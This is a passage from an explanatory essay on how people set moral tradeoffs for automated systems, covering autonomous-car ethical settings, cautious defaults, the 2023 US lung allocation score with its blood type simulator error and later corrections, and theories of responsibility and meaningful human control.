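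Three settings are enough if the car knows who will die. As it usually doesn't, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial that gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1 and the other person's life the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the action with the smaller result. With a passenger weight of 0.6, a 50 percent chance that swerving kills the passenger, and a 90 percent chance that staying on course kills a pedestrian, the results are:

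swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

stay on course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve. With equal weights, it would swerve even at that risk.

At a passenger weight of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10 percent risk, since 0.95 × 0.1 is more than 0.05 × 1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this and leave the limit to each legal system. A legislature could, for example, cap the weight at two thirds, so that the passenger's life would count at most twice as much as anyone else's. The car in this example would then swerve to spare the pedestrian.

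Deciding beforehand also changes the moral character of the choice. A driver with a second to react might stay on course and hit several people when swerving would have killed one bystander, and he can say that he didn't actively kill anyone. Someone who sets a dial the day before makes a deliberate choice whether the car is set to stay on course or to swerve. Contissa and colleagues conclude that the distinction between acting and failing to act then loses its moral force, and that in such a case, where the passenger is in no danger, the car should minimise deaths whatever the setting.

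A dial lets the passenger set the weights but not choose the formula that uses them, and the formula can change what the car does. Suppose staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90 percent chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60 percent chance. Minimising expected deaths means staying on course, with 0.9 deaths against 1.8. Minimising the risk to whoever is worst off means swerving, because 60 percent is less than 90. Contissa and colleagues find the second answer counterintuitive, reasoning that someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be should prefer the average risk of 22.5 percent from staying on course to the 45 percent from swerving.

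It is also unclear whether passengers should have the dial. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) compares it with a mandatory setting that is the same in every car. Contissa and colleagues' main practical argument for the dial is that people might refuse to buy cars with a compulsory impartial setting, and so miss the safety that automated cars could bring. If manufacturers chose the setting instead, competition for customers would push them to favour passengers. These are predictions, and the paper contributes legal analysis rather than an experiment with passengers.

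The passenger still may not change a pedestrian's risk except to lower it, using the altruistic half of the dial. An adult travelling alone may accept more danger than the law requires in order to protect others, but a parent with a child in the back seat has a weaker claim to do so.

### Priorities that change with the situation

A designer can combine one overall rule with different priorities for different situations. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) gives each context its own strict order of objectives. A robot might put speed first in an empty corridor and safety first near people. The method computes a policy for each context and then joins them into one.

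Combining the instructions can fail even if each is sensible by itself. Suppose one instruction sends an ambulance to the valley whenever the city is quiet, and another recalls it whenever the city has fewer than five vehicles. If its departure leaves the city with four, the crew could spend the night driving back and forth. The method checks for such loops and removes them. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a mobile robot. They assume someone has already defined the contexts and ordered the objectives in each, which they acknowledge raises ethical as well as technical questions.

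### Waiting safely for an answer

Sometimes the system can give people more time to decide by taking a cautious default action until somebody answers. Suppose heavy rain is raising the lake by 2 centimetres an hour and the water is 30 centimetres below the level at which houses flood. The council has 15 hours to respond. If the controller can halve the rise by opening the gates a little, the council has 30 hours and the farmers lose only a little water.

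A car's usual default is to brake. If hard braking cuts its speed by 7 metres per second every second, a car at 50 km/h stops in two seconds and about 14 metres. It would travel three times that distance if it kept its speed while a passenger spent three seconds on a question. A car can also brake before there is a dilemma, as when it slows down for a blind bend. Slowing down earlier makes every passenger's trip longer, so a regulator faces a tradeoff in deciding how early cars should do it.

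Stopping or waiting can be dangerous. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers the people behind it, and an ambulance dispatcher that waits for instructions leaves a patient without help. A default is useful when waiting does little harm and the decision-maker can still reverse the result. If neither is true, the system needs a full instruction.

Defaults also favour some people over others, and the effect accumulates. Suppose the council chose the middle lake, which meets 85 percent of irrigation demand, and each use of the cautious default lowers that figure by one percentage point. If the controller uses the default 20 times in a season, the farmers get 65 percent, less than they would have got with the low lake. The council would then have a policy it had never considered. The same happens when there are more questions than people can answer. If a city's grid produces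 10,000 dilemmas a day and its staff can answer 200, the system applies the default to the other 9,800.

The decision-maker should choose the default as carefully as the policy, and limit how often the system may use it before someone must review the matter.

### Correcting the choice afterwards

A system can also act first and ask people later how they liked it. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes a system that learns a set of policies, starts with a default, and moves step by step to others in response to users' reactions. Users don't have to describe their preferences or foresee situations.

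The drawback is that people suffer the harm before anyone corrects it. Suppose the health authority starts with policy A, reviews complaints once a month, and moves one step along the frontier each time, from A to B, then E, then C. With 1,000 rural calls a year, about 62 more rural calls are late during those three months than if it had started with C. About 670 fewer urban calls are late in that time, so the delay hurts rural callers but helps urban ones.

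Reactions to a policy may be misleading. In Boston, the families who were content with the new school times said little. A patient who dies waiting for an ambulance can't complain, and an urban patient whose ambulance came on time doesn't know that another policy would have delayed it. A system that adjusts only to reactions will increasingly serve the people who react most.

*Adaptive Alignment* describes a framework and its expected advantages but reports no experiment, and no later test of it seems to have appeared. *AI apology*, by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, reports an empirical evaluation of a related interactive method for aligning an agent's behaviour with what people want, but it doesn't test the newer proposal. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, deals with users whose preferences keep changing.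 According to *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, a summary from LIRIS, his computing laboratory in Lyon, Deschamps's method reuses what the system learned under one utility function when a similar one replaces it, and he evaluated it on four standard test problems. These tests measure how well software adapts to new preferences once it has them, but somebody still has to notice that the old ones are out of date.

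Where volume is the problem, the decision-maker can review a random sample instead of waiting for complaints. At two minutes each, 60 of the day's 10,000 automatic decisions take two hours. If the decision-maker would have disagreed with 5 percent of all the decisions, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A sample this small could easily miss a rare disaster, so the system should also send a person every case that involves serious harm. Sampling may be enough for heating and traffic lights, where mistakes are small and frequent, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian in front of a car.

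### Whether the fixed weights have come back

A system that acts on a number somebody set last year may not differ much from one that uses the engineer's formula. The number may be a threshold rather than a weight, but whoever sets it is still settling moral questions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) discusses an agent that has learned to put the rescue of a drowning person first. Even with that priority, the software that judges which actions are safe needs a cut-off, which the paper calls an "ethical hyperparameter", and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on its value.

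Stored answers also imply weights. The household that chose half heating on the cold evening acted as if the environment's weight was between 0.43 and 0.60. Full heating would have scored higher if the weight were below 0.43, and leaving the heating off would have scored higher if it were above 0.60.

QSOM-MORL explicitly uses fixed weights in one case. When several actions are acceptable, the system in Chaput's thesis takes the one with the highest sum of scores, which gives every objective equal weight. Suppose that on a third evening one action gets 92 percent for comfort and 60 for the environment, while another gets 62 and 88. Both pass the household's first set of thresholds. If perfect rewards would give both actions the same score on each objective, the system picks the first, by 152 points to 150, without telling anyone that there was a choice. A household that cares mainly about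 the environment would have picked the second. The thresholds therefore return a decision to users only when no action is acceptable, and the designer still decides the tradeoffs among acceptable ones. Asking users for a rule to apply in those cases would fix this with little effort.

Defenders of standing instructions can answer that, unlike an engineer's weights, these instructions are chosen by the right people, apply to particular situations, and can be revised. Whether the right people choose them depends on the system. A household has the right to decide how cold its own living room may be. But one of the four objectives in the smart grid was equity, and energy that one building takes from the local grid isn't available to the next. A threshold for equity should come from the residents together or from a public body, just as a limit on passengers' selfishness should come from the law.

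The second, stronger part of the answer is that instructions tied to situations can express preferences that fixed weights can't. Suppose the household chooses half heating on ordinary cold evenings but full heating when a baby is in the house, and the options have the same scores in both situations. The first choice implies an environmental weight above 0.43 and the second a weight below it, so no single set of weights produces both. Instructions can produce both, provided the system can detect the baby.

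Revision is the weakest part in practice. Chaput and colleagues say their algorithm can accommodate changed preferences but the interface needs more thought. In a later review, Deschamps and colleagues, who include Chaput and Matignon, list QSOM-MORL among the methods that put the user first but not among those that adapt to changing preferences. They also say an instruction might need to change because of an emergency, a new passenger in a shared taxi, or a concern like pollution that nobody had counted before. People often leave a setting alone even when they are free to change it, and an instruction that works silently gives them no occasion to think about it. An expiry date would help. If a household's 42 answers lapsed after a year, its members would have to confirm or change each one, and they could start with those the system had used most.

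So the objection is correct that a standing instruction is a fixed moral choice when it operates. It is more legitimate than a weight chosen by an engineer only if the person who gave it had the authority to do so, understood which situations it covered, and has a real chance to withdraw it.

### Situations nobody described

In a new situation where no action passes the thresholds and no stored description fits, QSOM-MORL asks the user. This works well if the user is awake. If the user is asleep, the published procedure has no further step, so a real system would need a cautious default.

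Two other kinds of surprise are more dangerous because they don't trigger a question. In one, the system scores an action as acceptable, but the score is unreliable because similar situations were rare in its training. In the other, the situation fits a stored description although something important has changed. For example, if a faulty boiler leaks carbon monoxide on a winter evening, every measurement the system takes could still match the household's description of a cold evening, and the system would turn the heating halfway up as instructed.

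Stored descriptions can also overlap. A user who creates one for freezing evenings and another for times when the battery is nearly empty may not notice that some evenings fit both. If the two call for different actions, the result could depend on which description the system checks first. When the user draws the second range, software can find the overlap and prompt the user to choose which instruction should take priority.

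A formula such as the car's dial gives an answer in any situation for which the car can estimate the risks, including ones that nobody thought of when setting it. This makes it suitable for emergencies, but it also means that the car doesn't signal when a situation is unfamiliar. A list of described situations has gaps, which reveal the cases people missed.

A system that has to act quickly can combine instructions left in advance with a general formula. It would first exclude anything the law or a person's rights forbid, then follow the narrowest instruction that fits. If none fits, or if its measurements are unlike anything in training, it would take the cautious default and call a person. It would use the general formula only when waiting would itself cause serious harm. The decision-maker should review every use of the formula soon afterwards, because each use means that nobody had left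 an instruction for that case.

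## A worked case: the United States lung allocation policy

On 9 March 2023 the United States began ranking everyone waiting for a donor lung by a new points formula. A committee had proposed the formula's weights after studying the achievable compromises using a dashboard from MIT. Researchers simulated different ways of allocating lungs and searched for the best ones using mathematical optimisation, not reinforcement learning. Much like the council with its dam, the committee had to choose among options a computer had worked out. Because the choice became national policy, officials could also compare the predictions with what happened to patients.

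### The score and the people who set it

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating donated organs. Its Lung Transplantation Committee proposes the rules for lungs, and its board of directors has the final vote. Volunteers from the clinical and patient communities sit on the committee. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit organisation, ran the network at the time. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) keeps the data and builds the simulators. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees all this work.

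Under the old rules, organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, offered lungs to one category of candidates after another, so a patient near the donor could come before a sicker one farther away. The new system, "continuous distribution", has no categories. Each candidate earns points for several attributes, and the candidate with the highest total comes first:

score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × survival after transplant + w₃ × closeness + …

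OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) lists each attribute's weight at launch, which is also the most points a candidate could earn for that attribute.

| Attribute | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having donated an organ in the past | 5 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 |
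| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital ("placement efficiency") | 10 |

The weights in the lung score are settings of the policy, like the height at which the dam's gates open, whereas the council's weights on floods and irrigation express how much the council cares about each result. Giving closeness 10 of the 100 points doesn't mean that travel makes up a tenth of what matters. Somebody has to run a simulation to learn how those 10 points would affect deaths or distances.

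### Choosing outcomes and computing the weights

OPTN committees used to pick a few sets of weights, ask for simulations, and revise the weights if the results looked bad. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from MIT and UNOS reversed this order. People first debated the outcomes they wanted, and software then searched for weights that would produce them.

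Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) call this approach "ethics-by-design" because it considers fairness from the start instead of checking for it at the end. In *Ethics-by-design*, they hoped it would let all stakeholders form judgements about the tradeoffs, whatever their technical expertise.

In one example, a user of the dashboard asks for the fewest possible deaths and sets two targets. The median distance between the donor's hospital and the recipient's must be no more than 200 nautical miles, and children under 12 must receive at least 3.96 transplants per patient-year of waiting, as they did under the old policy. Within seconds the dashboard returns a set of weights and a forecast. Deaths in the simulation fall from 1,077 to 932, and the weights meet both targets.

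A full simulation takes far longer than that, so the team did the slow work beforehand. In the method they describe, they draw many random sets of weights, simulate each one, and fit a simple formula to each outcome:

deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₆w₆ + γ

The dashboard has six weights because it combines the three biological attributes into one. Each β is the estimated change in the number of deaths as its weight rises, and γ is a constant. With similar formulas for distance and the other outcomes, finding the best weights becomes a linear optimisation problem, which a computer can solve almost at once. The user can then raise the target for children step by step and see how many deaths each step adds.

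Outcomes are easier to debate than weights. A parent on the committee can have a view about how long children should wait, but hardly anyone has a view about whether a child should get 18 extra points or 20. Papalexopoulos and colleagues report that the approach made a potentially contentious conversation civil and evidence-based. However, they designed the tool themselves and had no committee working without it for comparison.

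The dashboard still had a moral judgement built into it. If no policy could meet all the targets, the software minimised the sum of the percentage shortfalls. Missing the children's target by 5 percent, at about 3.76 transplants per patient-year, would count the same as sending lungs 210 miles instead of 200. A committee might think the children's shortfall much worse, and it could avoid this equal weighting by ranking its targets or relaxing them itself.

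### Deaths against distance

Sending lungs farther lets more of them reach the sickest patients, but the journeys take longer and cost more. For each of several limits on the median distance, the team found the policy with the fewest deaths on the waiting list. It also required that gaps in transplant rates between patient groups be no wider than before.

The old policy was dominated on these measures: in the simulation, the best new policies had the same median distance and over 100 fewer deaths a year. To choose among the best new policies, the committee had to weigh distance against deaths. When placement efficiency made up less than about 10 percent of the score, lungs travelled farther without saving many more lives. Above 10 percent, lungs travelled shorter distances but deaths rose at a significant rate. The committee chose 10 percent.

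A bend like this makes a choice easier to defend, but someone still has to decide that the few additional lives saved beyond it don't justify the extra travel. If a curve bends gradually, the bend also seems to move when the chart's axes are stretched. Instead of relying on the curve's shape, the committee could have asked how many extra miles it would accept to prevent one more death.

*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, a paper on the same project, projected that the new policy would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20 percent. The early results were consistent with this. According to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, 30 candidates died or became too sick and were removed from the list in the first three months, compared with 52 in the three months before. Transplants rose by 15.9 percent, and the median distance rose from 193 to 344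 nautical miles. A comparison of two short periods can't show how much of this was due to the policy, but HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* also records a lower death rate on the waiting list.

### The blood type error

A candidate with type O blood can normally accept lungs only from a type O donor, while type O lungs suit candidates of every blood type. Type O candidates therefore compete with everyone for the only lungs they can use. The old rules protected them by generally giving priority to candidates with the donor's blood type. The new score dropped that priority and instead gave points to people with hard-to-match blood types.

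The committee considered giving blood type more weight. But when SRTR simulated several versions of the score in 2021, type O candidates received transplants at a higher rate than before in all of them. The committee kept the weight at 5 percent because extra points seemed unfair to other candidates.

Type O candidates received nowhere near 5 points. The score converted the share of donors a candidate could not use, x, into points on a steep curve:

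points = 5 × (100ˣ − 1) / 99

About half of donors are incompatible with a type O candidate, so x is 0.5 and 100ˣ is 10. The result is 5 × 9 / 99, or about 0.455 points. No blood type is incompatible with every donor, so no candidate could have earned all 5 points.

An allowance of 0.455 points was small under the urgency formula in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). Before the 2025 revision, a candidate with an expected survival of 324 days in the next year earned about that many points for urgency, and one with an expected survival of 365 days earned none. A type AB candidate who was only slightly sicker than a type O candidate could therefore cancel out the type O allowance. An allowance of 5 points would have offset the urgency points of a candidate with an expected survival of just 166 days.

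In the three months after launch, transplants for type O candidates fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose. Type O candidates' share of all transplants dropped from 45.8 to 35.4 percent, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The share of type O lungs that went to type O recipients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 percent.

SRTR staff investigated why the forecast had been wrong and found that their simulator had let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The extra type O transplants in the forecast included incompatible ones that no hospital would have performed. The matching system protected real patients by screening out incompatible lungs, but the committee had based its decision on the faulty forecast.

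People who choose outcomes depend more on the simulator than people who choose weights directly. A doctor setting the weights by hand might have reasoned that type O candidates had lost their old protection and needed many points to compensate. The committee had a similar thought but concluded from the forecast that the points were unnecessary. The doctor could also have been wrong, for instance by giving type O candidates far too much priority. But when a forecast contradicts a simple biological argument, the committee should find out why before relying on the forecast.

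Comparing the simulator with past results might not have revealed the fault. Under the old rules, which put candidates with the donor's blood type first, a simulator without blood type screening could still send most lungs to compatible recipients. The missing check would matter much more once that priority was removed. Counting the incompatible donor-recipient pairs across all simulated transplants would have tested for the fault directly.

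Outsiders had little chance to look for such faults. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) criticises the public version of the simulator as an outdated "black box" that users could not easily change.

### Whether the MIT analysis had the same fault

The MIT team's tradeoff analysis may have been sound, because OPTN places the error in the 2021 version of the simulator, and Papalexopoulos and colleagues used the 2015 version, with patient data from 2009 to 2011. For the 2023 correction, a team associated with MIT again used the 2015 version, with changes that included a fix for the blood type problem found in the 2021 version. It is unclear from OPTN's description whether the 2015 version had the same problem before these changes.

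One of the original results gives some reason for doubt. The team simulated transplant rates for each blood type under 10,000 random sets of weights. As the weight on biological disadvantages rose, type O candidates received more transplants and the gaps between blood types widened, as we would expect if type O candidates already had a relatively high transplant rate. After the launch, however, they had the lowest rate of any blood type, so helping them narrowed the gaps. The missing check could explain the difference, but so could the old patient data or a different points scale.

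The committee used this analysis to help justify a low weight for blood type, so whether the fault was present matters for the policy itself. If it was, the curve of deaths against distance was probably too optimistic as well, because lungs that can go to anyone are easier to place with a very sick patient nearby. Neither OPTN nor the MIT team appears to have settled the question publicly.

The search was also limited, regardless of any error, because the dashboard varied the six weights but not the curves that turn a patient's attributes into points. It therefore could not offer a policy with the same 5 percent weight and a gentler curve for blood type.

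### The correction and its effects

In August 2023 the committee proposed a new blood type scale. Its analysts had tried weights from 0 to 20 percent, but keeping the weight at 5 percent and changing the curve generally helped type O candidates more without increasing deaths overall. The committee's leaders reviewed 11 scales and passed six on to the full committee, which compared four in detail.

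| Scale | Points for O | Points for B | Points for A | Estimated median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, straight line | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.70 | 399 |
| Original, gentle curve | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 408 |
| Stretched to 5, straight line | 5.00 | 3.83 | 1.40 | 467 |
| Stretched to 5, gentle curve | 5.00 | 2.24 | 0.30 | 409 |

The committee chose the stretched scale with a gentle curve. It gave type O candidates all 5 points, and lungs would travel only about 10 miles farther than under the original scale with a straight line. The board approved the change on 22 September after a two-week public comment period, shortened because of the urgency. The change took effect five days later.

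In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) compared periods of about six and a half months before and after the correction. They adjusted for differences in urgency, expected survival after transplant, height, antibodies and hospital. Before the correction, type O candidates received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of similar type A candidates. Afterwards, the type O rate rose 29 percent, to 0.52 times the type A rate from before the correction.

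They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected scale had been used from the start. They held the total number of transplants fixed, since changing the scale doesn't increase the supply of lungs.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| O | 57.8 more | 4.6 fewer |
| A | 48.5 fewer | 4.1 more |
| B | 9.5 fewer | 0.7 more |
| AB | About the same | About the same |

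The correction moved transplants and risk between groups, but total deaths would have stayed at about 105. The case for it is therefore one of fairness.

Lyden and colleagues call this estimate exploratory, and it depends on the assumption that the new scale, rather than a change in the available lungs, caused the shift between blood types. Many of the researchers also work for SRTR, whose simulator contained the error, though their finding that type O candidates still had the lowest transplant rate reflects poorly on the system. The composite score was not meant to equalise the rates completely, because it must also account for urgency and expected survival.

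The correction also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter candidates, although nobody had changed the points for height. Before it, candidates 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of those 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42. When one attribute counts for more in the total score, the others count for relatively less, so a committee that corrects one inequality has to check the others again.

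### Counting the patients affected

The public argument began months after the correction. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) describes a letter from the leaders of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, who complained that OPTN had left the error "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of a monitoring report. They wanted to know how many patients had been affected and what would prevent another such error.

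OPTN replied that it had informed people appropriately and that its monitoring had worked as intended. It refused to publish its analysis of the error's causes, arguing that participants speak more candidly in confidence. This is a reasonable argument for protecting what individual staff members said, but a weaker one for withholding the technical findings, which other groups could use to check their own simulators.

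The two sides also disagreed about the size of the harm. OPTN had reported about 35 fewer type O transplants than expected in the first three months. A University of Colorado team put the loss from the error at 138. The estimate depends partly on what the results are compared with. Type O transplants fell from 308 to 276, a drop of 32. But total transplants had grown, and if type O recipients had kept their 45.8 percent share, they would have received about 357, 81 more than they did. Lyden and colleagues' figure of 58 covers a longer period but compares the original scale with the corrected one, under which type O candidates still do worse than others.

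OPTN told the newspaper that nobody could accurately predict how many patients would have received a transplant or survived under another policy. It could still have published a range and explained the comparison behind each figure. Committees rely on similar estimates when they choose a policy, so uncertainty is a poor reason not to provide them when the policy goes wrong.

Lyden and colleagues cite an official report in which the death rate among type O candidates waiting for a transplant fell by about 32 percent after the new system launched, even though their transplant rate fell by about 15 percent. Those figures don't adjust for other changes. They also don't excuse the error, since type O candidates had been promised better access but got less.

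### What monitoring caught, and how fast

The committee had included the number of transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan to watch each group's access closely, so the first report, in July 2023, showed the problem and SRTR could trace it. Total transplants and total deaths both looked favorable, and a report limited to those totals would have hidden the problem.

Even so, the faulty scale stayed in use for 202 days. With roughly 260 transplants a month, a fall in type O's share from 45.8 to 35.4 percent would have been hard to attribute to chance after one month, provided the fall began immediately and the data arrived promptly. The committee could have asked for monthly counts and agreed in advance how large a fall would trigger an investigation. It could also have prepared a temporary remedy, such as restoring some priority for candidates with the donor's blood type.

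Hospitals can also ask a review board for an exception when they think the score underrates a patient. In the first three months, the number of registrations with at least one request rose from 38 to 120, though a new rule that let candidates request several exceptions may explain part of the rise. Exceptions help individual patients, but only if a hospital notices the problem and makes the case. Lyden and colleagues note that type O candidates used exceptions disproportionately, so the published transplant rates may understate how much the score itself disadvantaged them.

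### The board changes the balance

After the 2023 correction, the committee planned to improve type O candidates' access further, but OPTN's board told it to first address the fact that some organisations were offering lungs outside the official order. HRSA had found that this practice increased after continuous distribution began. On 20 November 2025 the board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent and reduce the other weights in proportion. It hoped that shorter journeys would make the order easier to follow. The proportional reduction lowered the maximum for blood type from 5 points to 4.72.

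The board cut the weight by only 0.28 points, but it also replaced the formula that turns distance into points. The new formula matters much more than the new weight, as the scores for hospitals at two distances show.

| Rule | Points at 400 nautical miles | Points at 1,000 nautical miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8.43 | 7.18 | 1.25 |
| After the change | 12.75 | 3.75 | 9.00 |

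Raising the weight by half without changing the formula would have increased the difference to only about 1.9 points. Suppose two candidates for a type O lung differ only in blood type and distance. One has type A blood and is 400 miles away, and the other has type O blood and is 1,000 miles away. The type O candidate came first under the earlier rule, by 12.18 points to 8.74, but the type A candidate now comes first, by 13.04 to 8.47. As with the original blood type scale, it was hard to tell from the percentages alone what the policy would do.

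The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' organisation, wrote to HRSA and OPTN in February, with the support of 17 other groups, to object that the board had overridden the lung committee's unanimous opposition. It also cited modelling from the committee's notes in which the change increased deaths on the waiting list, particularly among patients who are hard to match. The letter dates those notes to 23 November, three days after the vote, so it is unclear whether the board had seen the results. The board does have the legal authority to act, and giving lungs to people outside the official order undermines any set of priorities, including the committee's. But OPTN acknowledges that the change won't completely solve the problem, and the Foundation argues that in lung allocation the problem had already largely gone away.

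RT Magazine reports that researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University later modelled the change as well, and found that giving distance more weight pushes type O and other hard-to-match candidates further down the list.

The revised score took effect in May 2026, and HRSA (2026) invited public comments until 3 July. People could comment formally only after the board had voted, much as Boston's families saw their timetable only after it was final. The emergency rule expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it. HRSA's OPTN news in late November 2026 had no announcement of a final decision.

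### Other organs

OPTN intended to use continuous distribution for every organ. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* reports that its committees had begun work on kidneys, pancreases, livers and hearts, and that the MIT team had extended its collaboration to all four. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency has directed OPTN to pause related policy development until it has dealt with offers made outside the official order.

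Shin and colleagues have built a new lung simulator with separate modules for each part of the process, so researchers can replace one rule and test it without rebuilding the rest. Its results closely match national data from 2017 to 2019. Those years came before the points score, so a committee using the simulator for the next lung policy would first have to add the current rules and check its results against what has happened since 2023.

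## Recording the choice and answering for its results

Suppose the health authority chose ambulance policy E last year, and a man in one of the villages has died waiting for help. The authority is accountable for the policy if his family can find out who chose it, examine the reasons, and expect someone to correct it or make amends if those reasons were bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an explanation when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to work out who is responsible.

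### What an explicit choice puts on record

If an engineer had written an urban weight of 0.6 into the code, the service would be running policy B, and the family could learn little more than that number. When the authority picks E from a frontier, the family can also see which policies the authority rejected. The main alternative, C, would have reached 70 percent of urban calls in time, compared with 76 percent under E, and 80 percent of rural calls, compared with 66 percent. With 20,000 urban and 1,000 rural calls a year, E reaches 1,200 more urban patients in time and 140 fewer rural ones. The authority might reply that C misses its urban standard of 75 percent. The family, a newspaper or a court can then ask whether that standard was reasonable.

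The authority can't know whether E caused this man's death. Of every 100 rural calls, 34 are late under E and 20 under C. If everyone reached in time under E would also be reached in time under C, then 14 of the 34 patients reached late under E, about 41 percent, would have had a timely ambulance under C. The authority can still answer for a rule that raised his risk.

An engineer who computed and published the frontier would give the family the same evidence. Publishing the alternatives lets people criticize the choice, but it doesn't give the engineer the authority to make it.

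### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for a machine that learns. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for whatever the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for defects. Neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning after delivery, because no manual can describe what it will learn, and it has to make errors to learn. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to its building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this and the operator did nothing wrong, so nobody is responsible.

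Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best possible and can't justly be blamed for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. But this is a tradeoff, and somebody decided how many healthy people could be frightened by false alarms in order to catch one more cancer. A clinic that chose from several settings, knowing how many errors of each kind to expect, could answer for the number of false alarms it accepted, even though it couldn't predict which patients would get them.

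Matthias rejects statistics as an answer to the question of responsibility because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about a particular lift. He is right about particular errors, and a value vector is the same kind of statistic. But people also hold each other responsible for risks. A council that allows traffic at 50 km/h outside a school has to defend that limit without knowing which child a car might hit.

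A chosen tradeoff therefore closes part of the gap, as long as the dispatch software continues to follow it. If the software keeps learning, after six months it may be running a different policy from the one the authority approved. The authority could freeze the policy, or state how far its results may drift before members must approve it again.

### What counts as control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how much control people need to remain responsible for what a machine does. They begin with weapons but mean their answer to apply more widely. Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may only press a button when a light goes on. They set two conditions for meaningful human control.

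The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would have changed if either had been different. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

Neither condition requires a decision at the last second, so a choice made a year earlier can count as control. But the authority would fail the tracking condition if its menu had contained only A, B, C and D, because a member who wanted a service that met both standards could not have got one, whatever she answered.

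Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen at the health authority if the engineers know they have hardly any data on country roads in snow, but the chair, who will have to face the family, takes the 66 percent as exact. The engineers could prevent this by giving her a list of their least reliable figures and explaining it before she votes.

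Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully is to blame because they control it.

### Who answers for which part

| Who | Answers for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever defined the objectives | What the system scores and leaves out | Nobody scored the crews' breaks |
| Whoever built the model | The forecasts and the search for policies | The simulator assumed that country roads were faster than they are |
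| Whoever made the menu | Which options people saw, and how | E was on the frontier but not on the menu |
| Whoever chose | The balance between city and countryside | Members picked A without reading the rural figures |
| Whoever operates the system | Running the chosen policy and reporting problems | Dispatchers kept ambulances in the city to save fuel |

A wrong forecast doesn't automatically excuse the people who relied on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an airline pilot, who should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow a safe response to an emergency. The pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, and responsibility goes back to them if they did their part badly. Designers must also make such checks reasonably easy. By the same reasoning, the chair should ask whether anyone independent has tested the simulator, but nobody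 should expect her to find a mistake in its code.

Whoever makes the menu bears some responsibility for the choice made from it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain tells a visitor called Jim to select one prisoner for execution, and threatens to kill all of them if Jim refuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that the responsibility lies with the captain, who created the dilemma. Similarly, a contractor that offers only bad policies can't put all the blame on the chair for picking one. But if she could have sent the menu back, she shares the blame for accepting it.

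Dividing responsibility among five parties lets each one send the family on to the next. One body should therefore answer to the public for the whole service and then work out with its contractors who pays. For a public ambulance service, that body is the health authority.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can end up with most of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

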